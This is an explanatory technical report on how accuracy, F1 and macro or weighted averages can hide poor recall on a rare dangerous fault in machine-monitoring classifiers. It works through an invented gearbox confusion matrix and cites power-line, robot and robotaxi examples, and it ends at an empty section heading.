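# Per-class error analysis in safety-critical fault classifiers: how a high overall F1 can hide a dangerous rare fault

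## What a fault classifier does and how its errors are counted

A fault classifier is a model that assigns a sample of monitoring data from a machine to one class from a fixed list, either "normal" or one of several named faults. Engineers use these models on gearboxes, power lines, trucks and computing clusters, usually to decide whether someone should inspect the equipment before it fails. Developers tend to report a classifier's quality as a single number, such as accuracy (the share of samples that get the right label) or F1 (a score that combines missed cases with wrong labels). Per-class error analysis counts the errors separately for each fault, so a reader can see how often the model fails on a cracked shaft, for example, as well as how often it fails overall.

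*Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning* (Fink, Wang and colleagues, 2020) divides machine monitoring into detecting that a fault has begun, diagnosing its type and origin, and predicting how much useful life remains. A fault classifier covers detection and the part of diagnosis that names the fault's type. Many models do both in one step, while others use two. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* (Manikshete, Gujarathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for power transmission lines whose first stage only detects whether there is a fault and whose second stage names it.

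### The data behind a label

Most of the input comes from sensors. Fink and colleagues list temperature, pressure, flow, vibration and images, and a sample is typically one reading or a short window of readings. Raw readings seldom work well on their own, so engineers usually compute features from them, which are summary quantities that change when a part degrades. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018), a guide for helicopter operators, shows what this involves for a gearbox. The monitor records shaft vibration at the frequency of rotation and its multiples, gear vibration at the frequency with which the teeth mesh, and high-frequency energy and sharp impulses from bearings. The power-line classifier uses much simpler inputs: three currents and three voltages at each measuring point, plus twelve quantities calculated from those six.

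The other source is text, such as failure reports, maintenance records and event logs. These can serve as input to the classifier, and they can also supply the labels, the "true" class of each past sample. Technicians usually type these records by hand as free text, which makes them variable and sometimes ambiguous, as Fink and colleagues point out. If a record misstates what was wrong with the machine, the count of the classifier's errors can be wrong too.

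### Continue, inspect or stop

A fault classifier's label is useful because staff act on it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' vibration standard for industrial machines, IS/ISO 20816-3 (2022), distinguishes two kinds of limit. When vibration passes an ALARM limit, the machine can run on for a while as staff look for the cause. When it passes a TRIP limit, they must reduce the vibration at once or shut the machine down. The operator can therefore continue if nothing looks wrong, inspect, or stop. These limits concern only the size of the vibration. A fault classifier also names the fault, so staff know where to look and how urgently.

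Helicopter operators similarly separate advisory alerts from alerts after which the aircraft should not fly until maintenance staff have brought the reading back to an acceptable level. Both kinds go to people on the ground, because the Civil Aviation Authority does not consider the monitoring systems dependable enough to warn pilots in flight.

What a wrong label does depends on which way it is wrong. Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, put the maintenance side of this simply: an early and correct alarm leaves time to plan the repair, a false alarm leads to unnecessary work, and a missed or late detection leaves the system exposed to failure. (How bad that failure would be varies a great deal from fault to fault.)

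### Why dangerous faults are rare in the data

The faults that people most want to catch usually have the fewest recorded examples, in large part because of good maintenance. Fink and colleagues write that faults in safety-critical systems are rare to begin with, and that operators replace or refurbish components before they reach the end of their lives. Nobody then learns how the old part would have failed or what the sensors would have shown. Examples from other machines may not make up for the missing data, since fault patterns often depend on a machine's configuration and operating conditions.

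Wang and colleagues describe the same problem across a fleet. A few machines have complete run-to-failure histories, but many others, especially new ones and those whose parts are replaced early, have almost nothing but normal data. Even when a serious fault develops in service, it may leave few samples. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that some fatigue failures become detectable only a few hours before the part breaks.

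Engineers can make faults on purpose. The bearing data that Wang and colleagues use come from a test rig that ran for about 17 minutes before a fault shut it down. Inspection showed that six of the ten rivets in one bearing's cage had fractured. The Civil Aviation Authority recommends seeded-defect tests, in which engineers put a known defect into a component and check whether the monitor detects it. Simulation costs less than these physical tests, but simulated data can still be very lopsided. In the larger power-line dataset that Manikshete and colleagues use, 88.1% of the 578,923 samples are normal, and just under 1% are the rarest fault, a short circuit that joins all three phases to the ground.

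Laboratory datasets sometimes underrepresent healthy machines. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the widely used Case Western Reserve University bearing dataset contains only one healthy bearing configuration. The mix of classes in a dataset therefore depends partly on how the data were collected, and may not match the mix in operation.

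### A gearbox monitor with five classes

Consider a gearbox monitor, invented for illustration along with all its numbers. It has five possible labels:

- normal
- sensor drift, where the gearbox is sound but a sensor's readings slide away from the true value
- imbalance, where uneven mass makes a shaft vibrate as it turns
- bearing wear
- shaft crack

A shaft-crack label stops the machine. The other three fault labels call for an inspection while it runs on. The developers test the monitor on 10,000 samples whose true class they know, and get these counts:

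| True class | Predicted normal | Predicted sensor drift | Predicted imbalance | Predicted bearing wear | Predicted shaft crack | Row total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 8,950 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 9,000 |
| Sensor drift | 15 | 480 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 500 |
| Imbalance | 8 | 2 | 285 | 5 | 0 | 300 |
| Bearing wear | 7 | 1 | 3 | 169 | 0 | 180 |
| Shaft crack | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Column total | 8,989 | 503 | 308 | 192 | 8 | 10,000 |

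A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. Each row holds the samples that truly belong to one class, each column holds the samples to which the model gave one label, and the correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The row total is the support of a class, the number of true examples in the test set. Dividing it by the number of all samples gives the prevalence of the class. Shaft crack has a support of 20 and a prevalence of 0.2%. (Prevalence in service, the share of all samples there that belong to the class, may be quite different.)

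The axes of a published matrix are worth checking. The layout above follows the *confusion_matrix* function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, whose documentation warns that other references may arrange the axes differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the predictions in the rows, and also uses "prevalence" for the count of true examples instead of their share. A reader who swapped the axes of the matrix above would conclude that the test set held only 8 cracks and that the monitor had caught 6 of them.

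Every number off the diagonal is an error, and there are 110 errors in all. They fall into three groups:

- A miss is a real fault that the model labels normal. The first column holds 39 of these, below the top cell.
- A misidentification is a real fault that the model labels as a different fault. There are 21.
- A false alarm is a normal sample that the model labels as a fault. The first row holds 50.

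The Civil Aviation Authority uses "false alarm" only for an alert that led to unnecessary maintenance, and "false alert" for one that staff investigated and found to need no action. In this report, a false alarm is any normal sample that the classifier labels as a fault, whatever staff do next.

Misses and misidentifications can have separate causes, as the two-stage power-line classifier shows. Its first stage detected 88.9% of the faults in which a single line touches the ground, and its second stage named 99.9% of those correctly, so nearly all the errors on that fault were misses. Three-phase faults had a problem that better detection would not have fixed. Before Manikshete and colleagues added features that show whether current is flowing to the ground, the second stage named only 38.6% of three-phase faults correctly, largely because it confused them with three-phase faults that also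 involve the ground.

The crack row of the invented matrix is physically plausible. A growing crack in a rotor changes the vibration at multiples of the rotation frequency, but the Bureau of Indian Standards notes that these changes can be small compared with the vibration that occurs once per turn. A monitor that relies on the overall vibration level could easily miss them.

### Recall, precision and F1 for one class

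To score a single class, one sets it against all the others together. scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support*, the library's function for these scores, does the same for every class in turn, treating a problem with many classes as a collection of yes-or-no problems. For shaft crack, the question is simply "crack or not?", and three counts matter:

- True positives (TP) are cracks that the model labels as cracks. There are 6, in the cell where the crack row meets the crack column.
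- False negatives (FN) are cracks that the model labels as anything else. These are the rest of the crack row: 9 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 14.
- False positives (FP) are samples of other classes that the model labels as cracks. These are the rest of the crack column: 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2.

The remaining 9,978 samples are true negatives, which are neither cracks nor labelled as cracks. None of the three scores below uses them.

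In a monitor with only two classes, "normal" and "fault", every false negative is a miss and every false positive is a false alarm. With several fault classes, either can also be a misidentification. The 14 false negatives for shaft crack consist of 9 misses and 5 misidentifications. The 23 false positives for bearing wear consist of 13 false alarms and 10 other faults labelled as bearing wear. A misidentification counts twice, so a crack that the model labels as bearing wear is both a false negative for shaft crack and a false positive for bearing wear.

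Recall is the share of the true cases of a class that the model labels as that class:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 6 / 20 = 0.30

Precision is the share of the model's labels for a class that are correct:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 6 / 8 = 0.75

The two scores have the same numerator but different denominators. Recall divides by the row total, and Opitz describes it as an estimate of the probability that the model gives the right label, given a sample of that class. Precision divides by the column total and estimates the probability that a sample belongs to the class, given that the model has assigned it there. On the test set, three in four of this monitor's crack warnings were correct, so a maintenance engineer has reason to take one seriously. However, the monitor gave a crack warning for only three in ten of the cracked-shaft samples.

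F1 combines the two scores as their harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/precision and 1/recall. For one class, 1/precision is the column total divided by TP, and 1/recall is the row total divided by TP. Adding the two and simplifying gives a formula that one can read straight off the matrix:

F1 = 2TP / (row total + column total) = 12 / (20 + 8) = 0.43

The ordinary mean of 0.30 and 0.75 is about 0.53. F1 is the harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower score, so a class needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

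The same formula gives an F1 of 0.995 for normal, 0.957 for sensor drift, 0.938 for imbalance and 0.909 for bearing wear. The F1 for shaft crack is less than half that of bearing wear, the next-worst class.

Accuracy ignores class. It is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of samples: 8,950 + 480 + 285 + 169 + 6 = 9,890 correct labels out of 10,000, or 0.989. Vieira and colleagues call accuracy the most widely used metric for classifiers but consider it a poor guide to how a fault monitor will perform, because it treats false alarms and missed detections as equal and can hide a model's failure on rare but critical faults. This monitor catches only three in ten cracks, yet its accuracy would look excellent in a summary of test results.

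## Reading one fault class: its recall, its precision and where its errors go

The invented gearbox monitor labels 9 of its 20 cracked-shaft samples normal. Those 9 are 45% of the cracked-shaft samples, but only 0.1% of the 8,989 samples that the monitor labels normal. A published confusion matrix could show either percentage in the cell for these errors, and the two would give readers very different impressions of the monitor.

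### Dividing by rows and dividing by columns

If one divides every cell by its row total, each row shows how the monitor labels the samples of one true class. The rows add up to 100%, apart from rounding:

| True class (% of row) | Predicted normal | Predicted sensor drift | Predicted imbalance | Predicted bearing wear | Predicted shaft crack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 99.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
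| Sensor drift | 3.0 | 96.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Imbalance | 2.7 | 0.7 | 95.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Bearing wear | 3.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Shaft crack | 45.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |

This table is useful for planning for a fault that has not happened yet. The last row shows how often the classifier gives each label to a cracked shaft, and the diagonal holds the recall of each class. Each row uses only samples of its own class, so the number of normal samples in the test set does not affect the crack row.

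Dividing every cell by its column total gives the table for someone who has just received a label and wants to know what is probably true of the machine:

| True class (% of column) | Predicted normal | Predicted sensor drift | Predicted imbalance | Predicted bearing wear | Predicted shaft crack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 99.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 25.0 |
| Sensor drift | 0.2 | 95.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
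| Imbalance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 92.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Bearing wear | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 88.0 | 0.0 |
| Shaft crack | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 75.0 |

Now the columns add up to 100% and the diagonal holds the precision of each class. When the classifier predicted bearing wear on the test set, it was right 88.0% of the time. In another 6.8% of cases nothing was wrong, and in 1.6% the shaft had a crack. These percentages depend on the mix of classes in the test set, so they can change a good deal in service.

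The normal column is the most likely to mislead. It shows that 99.6% of normal labels are correct, but this isn't strong evidence that a normal label is safe to rely on, because there are too few cracks to affect the figure much. If the monitor had labelled all 20 cracks normal, the figure would have fallen only to 99.4%.

### Checking which division a published matrix uses

Plotting software offers both divisions and usually a third, which divides each cell by the total number of samples. scikit-learn and MATLAB's *confusionchart* function have options for all three, and in *confusionchart* the choice also changes the colours of the cells. Dividing by all 10,000 samples leaves every cell in the crack row below 0.1%, so the whole row would look nearly blank on a shaded chart.

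The axes vary too, even within MATLAB. *confusionchart*, introduced in 2018, puts the true classes in the rows, so its row summary gives recall. *plotconfusion*, introduced in 2008, puts the predicted classes there, so the percentages at the end of each row are precision. MathWorks plans to remove the older function, but engineers have had many years to publish charts made with it.

Adding up the percentages shows whether a matrix is normalized by row or by column, but not which axis holds the true classes. The axis labels should show that. If they are missing, the reader can use the support of each class, because the totals along the true-class axis in a matrix of raw counts must match the supports. If a paper reports recall in a separate table, the diagonal of a matrix normalized by true class should match it.

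### Why F1 is not a safety figure

F1 will not help a reader to notice swapped axes. For one class, its formula in terms of the separate counts is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

False negatives and false positives have equal weight in F1, so swapping their counts doesn't change it. The monitor has 14 false negatives and 2 false positives for shaft crack. If those counts were swapped, recall would rise from 0.30 to 0.75 and precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.30, but F1 would still be 0.43.

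This symmetry is a problem whenever a missed fault and a false alarm have different consequences. Suppose that engineers test two monitors on 100 cases of one fault:

- The first monitor misses 15 of the faults and raises no false alarms. Its F1 is 170 / 185 = 0.919.
- The second monitor catches all 100 and raises 18 false alarms. Its F1 is 200 / 218 = 0.917.

The first monitor has a very slightly higher F1. It might be the right choice if the fault is minor and each inspection means dismantling the machine. If the fault can destroy the gearbox, I expect almost any operator would accept 18 needless inspections to avoid 15 misses. Choosing between the monitors requires an estimate of how bad each kind of error is, which F1 does not include.

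*Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) describes a system that takes in camera images and motion-sensor readings from industrial robots and labels each sample clean, sensor failure or camera failure. It was tested on simulated data with injected faults. The average F1 score across the three classes was 0.933, and precision was above 99% for both kinds of failure. However, the system labelled 15.9% of sensor failures and 13.9% of camera failures clean. It confused the two kinds with each other less than 0.2% of the time, so nearly all its errors on faulty samples were misses.

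For sensor failures alone, precision was 0.997, recall 0.839 and F1 0.911, so the system failed to identify 161 of every 1,000 sensor failures. A system with precision of 0.839 and recall of 0.997 would have the same F1 but would fail to identify only 3 of every 1,000.

Altinses and Schwung regard the near-absence of false alarms as critical because false alarms can cause costly downtime. That is reasonable for some plants, but their design also makes a miss matter more than it would in a system that only raises alarms. The system corrects data only when the detector finds a fault, so missed faults reach later applications uncorrected. They write that these applications receive "a guaranteed valid representation", which is inconsistent with a detector that misses roughly one faulty sample in seven.

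They suggest that the missed faults are faint and fall within the normal variation of clean data. If so, leaving them uncorrected may do little harm. The class scores cannot show whether this is true, because recall weights a barely visible disturbance and a blocked camera equally.

### Where the errors go

F1 also does not depend on which wrong label a fault receives. When the gearbox monitor labels 9 cracks as normal, the machine keeps running and nobody inspects it. When it labels another 5 as bearing wear or imbalance, a technician at least comes to look at the gearbox. The F1 for shaft crack would still be 0.43 if the monitor had labeled all 14 as normal, or all 14 as bearing wear.

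One way to sort errors by their consequences is to group the classes by the response they trigger. For each cell off the diagonal, one asks whether staff would have acted differently if the label had been right. Sensor drift, imbalance and bearing wear all call for an inspection, so their rows and columns can merge:

| Right response | Continue | Inspect | Stop | Row total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
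| Continue (normal) | 8,950 | 48 | 2 | 9,000 |
| Inspect (sensor drift, imbalance, bearing wear) | 30 | 950 | 0 | 980 |
| Stop (shaft crack) | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |

Of the 110 errors in the original matrix, 16 disappear because they confuse faults that both call for an inspection. The share of samples that get the right response is 99.1%, barely above the accuracy of 98.9%. The bottom row is more useful because it shows that 11 of the 20 cracks lead to some action, but only 6 lead to the right one.

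How reassuring the 5 in the middle are depends on what an inspection involves. A technician who has come to check a worn bearing might see the crack, or might replace the bearing and restart the machine. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that some fatigue failures give only a few hours' notice, so an inspection next week could be no better than a miss. Developers can therefore group faults well only if they know what staff actually do after each label, and how soon. Two faults that both call for "an inspection" on paper may belong in separate groups if a technician would open a different part of the machine for each.

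### When the wrong response is worse than none

Responding to a real fault is not always better than doing nothing, although the natural order of the gearbox responses, from continuing through inspecting to stopping, can suggest that it is. The best-documented example I know of comes from a driverless car. Its software classified collisions instead of machine faults, but there too the label selected an action.

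On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an unoccupied robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. Its software was designed to choose between staying put and pulling over, based partly on where on the car the impact occurred. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and directed the car to pull over.

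Cruise (2024) later released an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent that explains how this happened. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which locate objects with laser light, had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and it pointed towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. Because the system labelled the collision a side impact, the car began a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. It set off again about a twentieth of a second after coming to rest, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

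Exponent identifies the side-impact label as the root cause of this second movement. An error in the car's map contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Cruise has said that it reached the same findings in its own analysis. The company recalled the software on all 950 units and reported that the car would have stayed where it was with the update.

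A test of whether the software could detect collisions would have counted this one as a success, but the label that mattered was the location of the impact. Exponent found that the software's patchy recognition of the pedestrian as a person did not contribute to its choice of manoeuvre. Cruise had, in effect, already grouped those classes by response, since the software handled any object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. This grouping worked well for the type of object but could not protect against an error about which side of the car was hit, because those two labels led to opposite actions.

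A complete miss would not necessarily have been better, because a car that registered no collision might have driven on. But once this car had stopped, the safest thing it could do was stay still, and the wrong label caused it to move. Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. The software had sent a request for guidance to Cruise's remote staff but started the manoeuvre without waiting for a reply.

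Before counting a misidentification in a table of grouped responses as a partial success, the developers should work out what the response to the predicted fault would do to a machine that has the true fault. If that response could make things worse, the cell belongs with the most serious errors, even though the monitor detected that something was wrong.

### Two-stage monitors

In a two-stage monitor, such as the power-line pipeline of Manikshete and colleagues, a fault gets the right label only if both stages succeed. For any one type of fault, then:

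end-to-end success = detection rate × naming accuracy

Naming accuracy here means the share of detected faults that the second stage names correctly. The multiplication is exact only with that definition. If developers test the second stage on every fault, including those the first stage would miss, the product can be too high or too low.

The same split works for a single-stage monitor and can separate missed faults from misnamed ones. The gearbox monitor gives some fault label to 11 of the 20 cracks and names 6 of those 11 correctly, so its recall for cracks is 11/20 × 6/11 = 0.30. It misses nearly half the cracks and misnames nearly half of those it detects. For bearing wear, it detects 96% of cases and names 98% of those correctly.

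Manikshete and colleagues report these figures for their larger dataset:

| Fault type | Detection rate | Naming accuracy | End-to-end success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Line fault | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| Two lines to ground | 94.5% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Three-phase | 95.8% | 98.4% | 94.3% |
| Three-phase to ground | 94.6% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| Line to line | 93.9% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Single line to ground | 88.9% | 99.9% | 88.8% |

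The single line-to-ground fault has the highest naming accuracy but the lowest end-to-end success. Someone who saw only the second-stage scores would think the pipeline handles this fault best. The line fault has the highest end-to-end success, despite having the lowest naming accuracy.

The pattern for single line-to-ground faults also appears in a second, independently produced dataset of 12,001 simulated samples. The first stage detected only 88.6% of these faults, but the second stage named every detected one correctly, so a better naming model would not improve the results for this fault type.

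End-to-end success cannot exceed the detection rate, and this limit matters most when a fault looks almost normal. The main part of the first stage learns what normal readings look like and flags samples that differ from them. On its own, it detected 0.9% of line faults in the larger dataset, so a perfect second stage would have correctly classified fewer than one in a hundred. Manikshete and colleagues added a detector trained specifically on line faults, which raised the detection rate to the 98.5% in the table but also raised the false alarm rate on normal samples from 1.5% to 5.3%.

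Those false alarms are also absent from the second-stage scores. Manikshete and colleagues trained the second stage only on real faults, so it has no normal label and assigns a fault type to every false alarm. They report a second-stage precision between 0.95 and 1.00 for every fault type, but they calculated it only on real faults that the first stage had detected. Normal samples outnumber faulty ones in this dataset by more than seven to one, and 5.3% of the normal samples raise false alarms, so about three in ten of the samples that reach the second stage would have nothing wrong with them. A fault label from the whole pipeline is therefore much less reliable than the second-stage precision suggests.

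## How accuracy, weighted F1 and macro F1 can hide the worst class

The gearbox monitor's F1 scores run from 0.995 for normal down to 0.429 for shaft crack. Developers who want a single number have to combine scores like these, and the result depends mostly on how much weight each class gets. Here are six summaries of the same confusion matrix, where K is the number of classes, pᵢ is the prevalence of class i and Rᵢ is its recall:

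| Summary | Formula | Gearbox monitor |
|---|---|---:|
| Accuracy | correct labels / all samples | 0.989 |
| Weighted F1 | p₁F1₁ + … + pₖF1ₖ | 0.989 |
| Macro F1 | (F1₁ + … + F1ₖ) / K | 0.845 |
| Macro recall | (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / K | 0.829 |
| Geometric mean of recalls | (R₁ × … × Rₖ)^(1/K) | 0.761 |
| Worst-class recall | the lowest Rᵢ | 0.30 |

All six are correct, so a developer could honestly describe this monitor with 0.989 or with 0.30.

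### How little a rare fault weighs in accuracy and weighted F1

Accuracy looks like a plain count, but it is also a weighted average. The number of correct labels in a class is its support times its recall, so

accuracy = p₁R₁ + … + pₖRₖ

Shaft crack has a weight of 0.002 in this sum. The monitor's accuracy would have been 0.990 if it had caught all 20 cracks and 0.988 if it had caught none. Weighted F1 applies the same weights to the per-class F1 scores, so shaft crack can add at most 0.002 to it.

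Papers sometimes list micro F1 next to accuracy as if it were further evidence. To get micro F1, one adds up the true positives, false negatives and false positives of all the classes and puts the totals into the usual F1 formula. When every sample has one true label and gets one predicted label, the result always equals accuracy. This is because every error counts once as a false negative and once as a false positive, so the two totals are the same. The gearbox monitor has 9,890 correct labels and 110 errors:

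micro F1 = 2 × 9,890 / (2 × 9,890 + 110 + 110) = 9,890 / 10,000 = 0.989

Micro F1 differs from accuracy when a class is left out of the count, as *Why only Micro-F1?* (Harbecke, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out. The paper studies models that name the relation between two things mentioned in a text, and researchers in that field usually leave out the "no relation" class. A fault monitor's score can likewise leave out the normal class. The gearbox monitor's four fault classes together have 940 true positives, 60 false negatives and 71 false positives, which gives a micro F1 of 0.935. That is more informative than 0.989, because 9,000 mostly easy normal samples no longer dominate the score. But cracks are only 2% of the faults, so they still hardly affect it.

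F1 for a single class always lies between precision and recall, but weighted F1 may not, according to the scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*. This can help readers recognise weighted F1. For the gearbox monitor, weighted precision is 0.9889, weighted recall is 0.9890 and weighted F1 is 0.9887, slightly below both.

More elaborate statistics do not necessarily help. Cohen's kappa rescales accuracy so that the agreement one would expect by chance scores zero, and the Matthews correlation coefficient does something similar with a different denominator. Both come to 0.941 for this monitor. Harbecke and colleagues propose weights between the two extremes, such as the support of each class raised to the power of three quarters. This would raise the weight of shaft crack from 0.2% to 0.8% and lower the average F1 to 0.980. (Developers can also set the weights by how much each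 fault matters, which requires a judgement about costs.)

### What macro averaging puts right

Macro averages give each of the K classes the same weight, 1/K, however few samples it has, so they expose a classifier that has learned only the common class. Accuracy can hide such a classifier. If a dataset has 99 samples of one class for every sample of another, a model that always predicts the first class is 99% accurate (van Zyl and Engelbrecht, 2025, *Analysis of classification metric behaviour under class imbalance*).

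For *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) simulated short circuits on a 90 kV power network and trained classifiers on 20-millisecond windows of voltage and current. The 11 classes are ten types of short circuit and one class for windows in which no fault begins. That last class makes up 89.7% of the 261,638 windows, so a classifier can reach 89.7% accuracy by always predicting it, without detecting any faults. Oelhaf and colleagues put the macro F1 of such a classifier at about 0.09 and chose macro F1 as their main score for this reason.

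The other averages follow from the prevalence alone. This table compares that trivial classifier with a gearbox monitor that labels everything normal:

| Summary | Power network, always "no onset" | Gearbox, always "normal" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.848 | 0.853 |
| Macro recall | 0.091 | 0.200 |
| Macro F1 | 0.086 | 0.189 |

Weighted F1 therefore offers little protection against a useless classifier, even though people often choose it because their classes are unbalanced. Oelhaf and colleagues trained one such classifier, a linear model with a macro F1 of 0.095, which is about what always predicting "no onset" would score.

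Their reference model, a simple neural network, had a macro F1 of 0.991. This average did not hide a weak class, since F1 for the ten fault types ranged only from 0.987 to 0.996 in the windows where a fault began.

Opitz shows that macro recall estimates the probability that the model correctly labels a sample drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. Catching one more crack would raise the gearbox monitor's macro recall by 0.01, as much as correctly labelling another 450 normal samples.

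This sensitivity is a drawback when a class has very few samples. Harbecke and colleagues compared two language models on a test set in which one class had a single sample. The first model led by 0.7 points on micro F1 but trailed by 5.1 points on macro F1, and that one sample considerably affected the macro scores.

In a macro average, a high score on one class can also offset a low score on another. Opitz re-examined a contest that ranked 37 systems by macro recall on labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%, for a macro recall of 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, for a macro recall of 66.9%. If the classes had been faults that each had to be caught reliably, the fifth-placed system would have been the safer choice, because its lowest recall was 64.0% rather than 51.4%.

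The geometric mean of recalls narrowly reverses the order of those two systems (66.8% against 66.5%). It multiplies the recalls instead of adding them, so a low one pulls the result down further, and a class with zero recall makes the score zero. For one sample from each of the five gearbox classes, the probability that the monitor labels all five correctly is the product of the recalls, about 0.26. The geometric mean is the fifth root of this product, 0.761. This is still much closer to the recall for bearing wear than to the recall for shaft crack.

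### Which averages treat the classes equally

Opitz tests the common scores for five properties:

- **Monotonicity:** a correct label never lowers the score, and an error never raises it.
- **Class sensitivity:** the effect of a correct label or an error can depend on the classes involved.
- **Class decomposability:** the score is an unweighted mean of scores for the separate classes.
- **Prevalence invariance:** the score stays the same if a class gets more or fewer samples but the model makes the same proportions of errors on it.
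- **Chance correction:** random guessing cannot exceed a known score that depends only on the number of classes.

| Score | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Macro F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
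| Geometric mean of recalls | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Macro F1 depends on how common each class is in the test set, because it includes precision. Suppose the gearbox test set had 90,000 normal samples instead of 9,000 and the monitor made the same proportion of errors on them. There would be ten times as many false alarms but no more real faults, so the precision of every fault class would fall. Macro F1 would drop from 0.845 to 0.706, while accuracy would rise from 0.989 to 0.994 and macro recall would stay at 0.829. Macro F1 scores from test sets with different mixes of classes are therefore hard to compare, even though each score weights all its classes equally.

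Weighted F1 has only class sensitivity. Because it lacks monotonicity, an additional error can raise the score. For example, a monitor correctly names all 10 samples of one fault but always confuses two other faults with each other, on 100 samples of each. Its weighted F1 is 10/210, or 0.048. If the monitor then gets an eleventh sample of the first fault wrong, the F1 for that fault falls from 1 to 0.952, but its weight in the average grows from 10/210 to 11/211, so weighted F1 rises to 0.050.

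This rarely matters in practice. Opitz's formula for the effect of an added error implies that weighted F1 can rise in this way only while it is below 0.5, and nobody would install a monitor with a score that low. A much larger problem is that weighted F1 gives a rare class almost no weight.

Macro recall has all five properties, but it is not necessarily the best score for a fault monitor, because false alarms barely change it. They lower the recall of only one class, normal. If the gearbox monitor raised 500 false alarms on its 9,000 normal samples instead of 50, split among the fault classes in the same proportions, macro recall would fall only from 0.829 to 0.819, while macro F1 would fall from 0.845 to 0.700. Opitz declines to name a best score and suggests reporting more than one, such as accuracy and macro recall.

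### Two scores called macro F1

Researchers use two different formulas for macro F1. The one in the table at the start of this section averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other first averages precision over the classes, then averages recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results:

F1 of averages = 2 × macro precision × macro recall / (macro precision + macro recall)

The gearbox monitor has a macro precision of 0.901 and a macro recall of 0.829. Calculating F1 from these two averages gives 0.863, while averaging the per-class F1 scores gives 0.845. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the first method never gives a lower score than the second. The two scores are equal only if precision equals recall in every class, and they can differ by as much as 0.5.

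Averaging the F1 scores of each class can give a very different result from calculating F1 from average precision and average recall. The large gaps occur when some classes have high precision and low recall and others have the reverse. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a model correctly labels 100 samples from each of two classes but mislabels another 10,000 from the second class as the first. The first class has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, and the second has the opposite. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the average F1 is 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the F1 calculated from those averages is 0.505.

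A monitor that labels most cases of a fault normal can have high precision but very low recall for that fault. For example, a gearbox monitor that catches only 1 of the 20 shaft cracks, labels the other 19 normal and makes no other errors has an F1 of 0.095 for shaft crack. The average of its class F1 scores is 0.819, but the F1 calculated from its average precision and average recall is 0.895, because the perfect precision on cracks offsets much of the very low recall.

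The choice of macro F1 formula can also change which of two models ranks higher. Opitz and Burst give two confusion matrices where a stronger bias towards one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the average F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaging the class F1 scores, or at least stating which formula was used.

Both versions of macro F1 are used in fault diagnosis. The survey *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024) defines it as the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, while scikit-learn averages the F1 scores of the classes. *SCORE-LM* (2026), a paper on a system that diagnoses faults from radar data, also averages the class scores, but only over its four faults, leaving out the healthy class. Leaving out the normal class would lower the gearbox monitor's macro F1 from 0.845 to 0.808.

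Authors often do not say which version of macro F1 they mean. Opitz checked 42 papers that introduced contests in language classification and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their score. One team had developed its model without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 differently. If a paper also gives macro precision and macro recall, a reader can sometimes work out the formula. An F1 calculated from those two averages always lies between them, so a macro F1 outside that range must come from another calculation, most likely the average of the class F1 scores.

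### How low the worst class can be

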